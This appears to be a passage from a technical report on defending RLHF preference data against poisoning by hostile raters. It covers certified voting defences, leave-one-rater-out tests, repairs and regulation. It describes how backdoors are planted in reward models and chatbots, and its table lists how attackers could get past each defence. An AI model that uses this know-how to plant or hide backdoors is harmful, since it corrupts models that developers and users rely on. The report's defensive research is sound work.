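| Parts | Flips tolerated for at least half of test images | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |

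These results assume that the attacker can't change the images, so every model can learn general features from all of them and needs only its own share of the labels. When the attacker could also add images, the best guarantee covered nine added images, with an accuracy of 70%. For preference data, the setting with the stronger guarantee resembles a rater who only compares answers, and the other resembles a rater who also writes prompts.

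*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the attacker has to poison training data for the trigger to work. No one needs to know the trigger for the guarantee to hold.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the idea to DPO. The researchers split Anthropic's preference data into 20 parts, trained a model of about 1 to 4 billion parameters on each, and had the models vote on every token of the reply. They calculated guarantees against one to nine poisoned pairs and report that the length of text guaranteed to be harmless remained "non-trivial even under high perturbation budgets".

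Nine pairs is far fewer than the 212 poisoned pairs Rando and Tramèr needed to backdoor their reward model. A guarantee against 212 would take at least 424 models, each trained on only about 100 of their 42,500 comparisons. A guarantee against the roughly 2,130 pairs that planted the backdoor in their finished chatbot would take more than 4,200 models, each trained on about ten comparisons. Every model would also have to run for every token a user receives.

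There may be no algorithm much better than voting among separate models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes at least $n$ clean examples to learn, a dataset of $N$ examples can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. The paper concludes that, if this is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the models learn from as few examples as possible.

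Dividing the data by rater would make the guarantee more useful. If all of one person's labels go into the same part, that person can change only one vote, however many false labels they supply. Twenty models could then withstand up to nine hostile raters if the unaffected models all agreed. The parts would be very uneven if a few people did most of the labeling, and a person with several accounts could affect several parts. The idea follows from Levine and Feizi's argument but appears to be untested on preference data. A developer could reduce the computation needed to serve users by voting only among reward models, which aren't run when people use the chatbot, but the guarantee would then cover only the scores and not the finished chatbot.

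### Testing the finished model

Ordinary test scores reveal little about a backdoor, as Rando and Tramèr found with their reward models. OWASP explains that developers usually test normal cases, while an attacker picks inputs that those tests don't contain. People can't read a trigger from the model's parameters either.

A developer can learn more by training one reward model on all the labels and another without a given rater's data, then comparing their scores on that rater's prompts. If the rater planted a trigger word, those prompts contain it, so the developer doesn't have to guess it. In a case like Rando and Tramèr's, the model trained on all the labels would pick the safer answer on the poisoned prompts about 28% of the time, and the other model about 73%. The two would hardly differ on other raters' prompts.

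This test measures what a rater taught the model, which is easier to establish than what the rater intended. Some differences will come from randomness in training, so the developer should first compare several models trained on the same data. Even a large difference isn't proof of harm, because an honest rater with unusual views would also produce one. The developer has to read the answers and decide whether the change is acceptable.

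Leaving out each of 40 raters in turn requires training 40 extra reward models. It would take less compute to leave out a fifth of the raters at a time, as Ouyang and colleagues did for another purpose, and then split any group that stands out. Influence functions could narrow the search further.

The method works best against a lone attacker. If ten attackers each poison 0.5% of the data with the same trigger, removing one attacker's labels still leaves 4.5% of the data poisoned, so the models trained with and without those labels will behave similarly. A model trained only on labels from trusted staff would be a better baseline, but it would have much less training data. Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model in a similar way, to rank a poisoned policy's answers.

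If a test does find a backdoor, the safest repair is to remove the rater's data and retrain every stage that used it. OWASP also lists repairs that take less work, such as further training on clean data and pruning, which removes parts of the network that normal tasks don't need. Another, selective amnesia, erases both the task and the backdoor from the model, then teaches it the task again. This can take as little as 0.1% of the original data, but OWASP's speed figures come from classifying handwritten digits. The closest evidence for chatbots comes from Sanderson and colleagues, who found that training on clean preferences almost disabled a backdoor from supervised fine-tuning.

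### Matching defences to unsafe control actions

The hazard analysis listed four unsafe control actions by a rater: skipping a dangerous pair (UCA-1), preferring the harmful answer (UCA-2), correcting a label too late (UCA-3) and applying old guidelines (UCA-4). Most of the defences limit the effect of these actions on training rather than prevent them.

| Defence | Action constrained | How an attack could still succeed |
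|---|---|---|
| Different people write and judge | UCA-2 with a trigger | An accomplice judges the prompt |
| Several raters, assigned at random | UCA-1 and UCA-2 | Accomplices concentrate on one project |
| Cap on each person's share | UCA-2 and UCA-4 | One person uses several accounts |
| Records of raters and guideline versions | UCA-3 and UCA-4 | Nobody notices the problem |
| Separate prompts for PPO | UCA-2 with a trigger | The trigger occurs in ordinary prompts |
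| Trigger search and influence functions | UCA-2 | The trigger is a common phrase, or nobody suspects the bias |
| Correction for random flips | UCA-2 by a careless rater | The attacker chooses the flips |
| Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K | UCA-2 | Flips fall on lower-impact pairs |
| Voting among separate models | UCA-1 and UCA-2 | Poison reaches too many parts |
| Comparison without one rater's data | UCA-2 | Others use the same trigger |

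Skipped pairs and old guidelines mostly need administrative fixes. The vendor can send a skipped pair to another rater and track who skips which subjects. If each label includes the version of the guidelines the rater used, the developer can find labels made under old versions and have those pairs relabeled. To avoid corrections that come too late, the developer can keep new labels out of training until reviewers have checked a sample.

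### Official guidance and law

OWASP's guidance is voluntary and has no effective date. OWASP asks developers to protect RLHF datasets and reward functions much as they protect software, by restricting access, tracking versions and having different people write, review and release changes. It also recommends checksums, which reveal whether someone has altered a stored file of labels but not whether a rater submitted a false label. OWASP says standard data quality checks aren't enough against deliberate manipulation.

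The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an updated taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. It treats control over training labels as a capability an attacker may have, and describes defences such as cleaning the data and training more robustly. The taxonomy is voluntary, so it imposes no duties on companies that buy or supply labels.

The EU AI Act does impose duties, mainly on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These providers must cover annotation and labelling in their management of training data, describe their labelling procedures in technical documentation where relevant, and take measures against data poisoning where appropriate. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already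 regulates, such as medical devices.

The EU AI Act doesn't automatically classify a general chatbot as high-risk. Since 2 August 2025, it has separately required providers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from and how they selected and cleaned it, among other duties. It doesn't specify how many people must judge a preference pair, or how much of a dataset one person may label.
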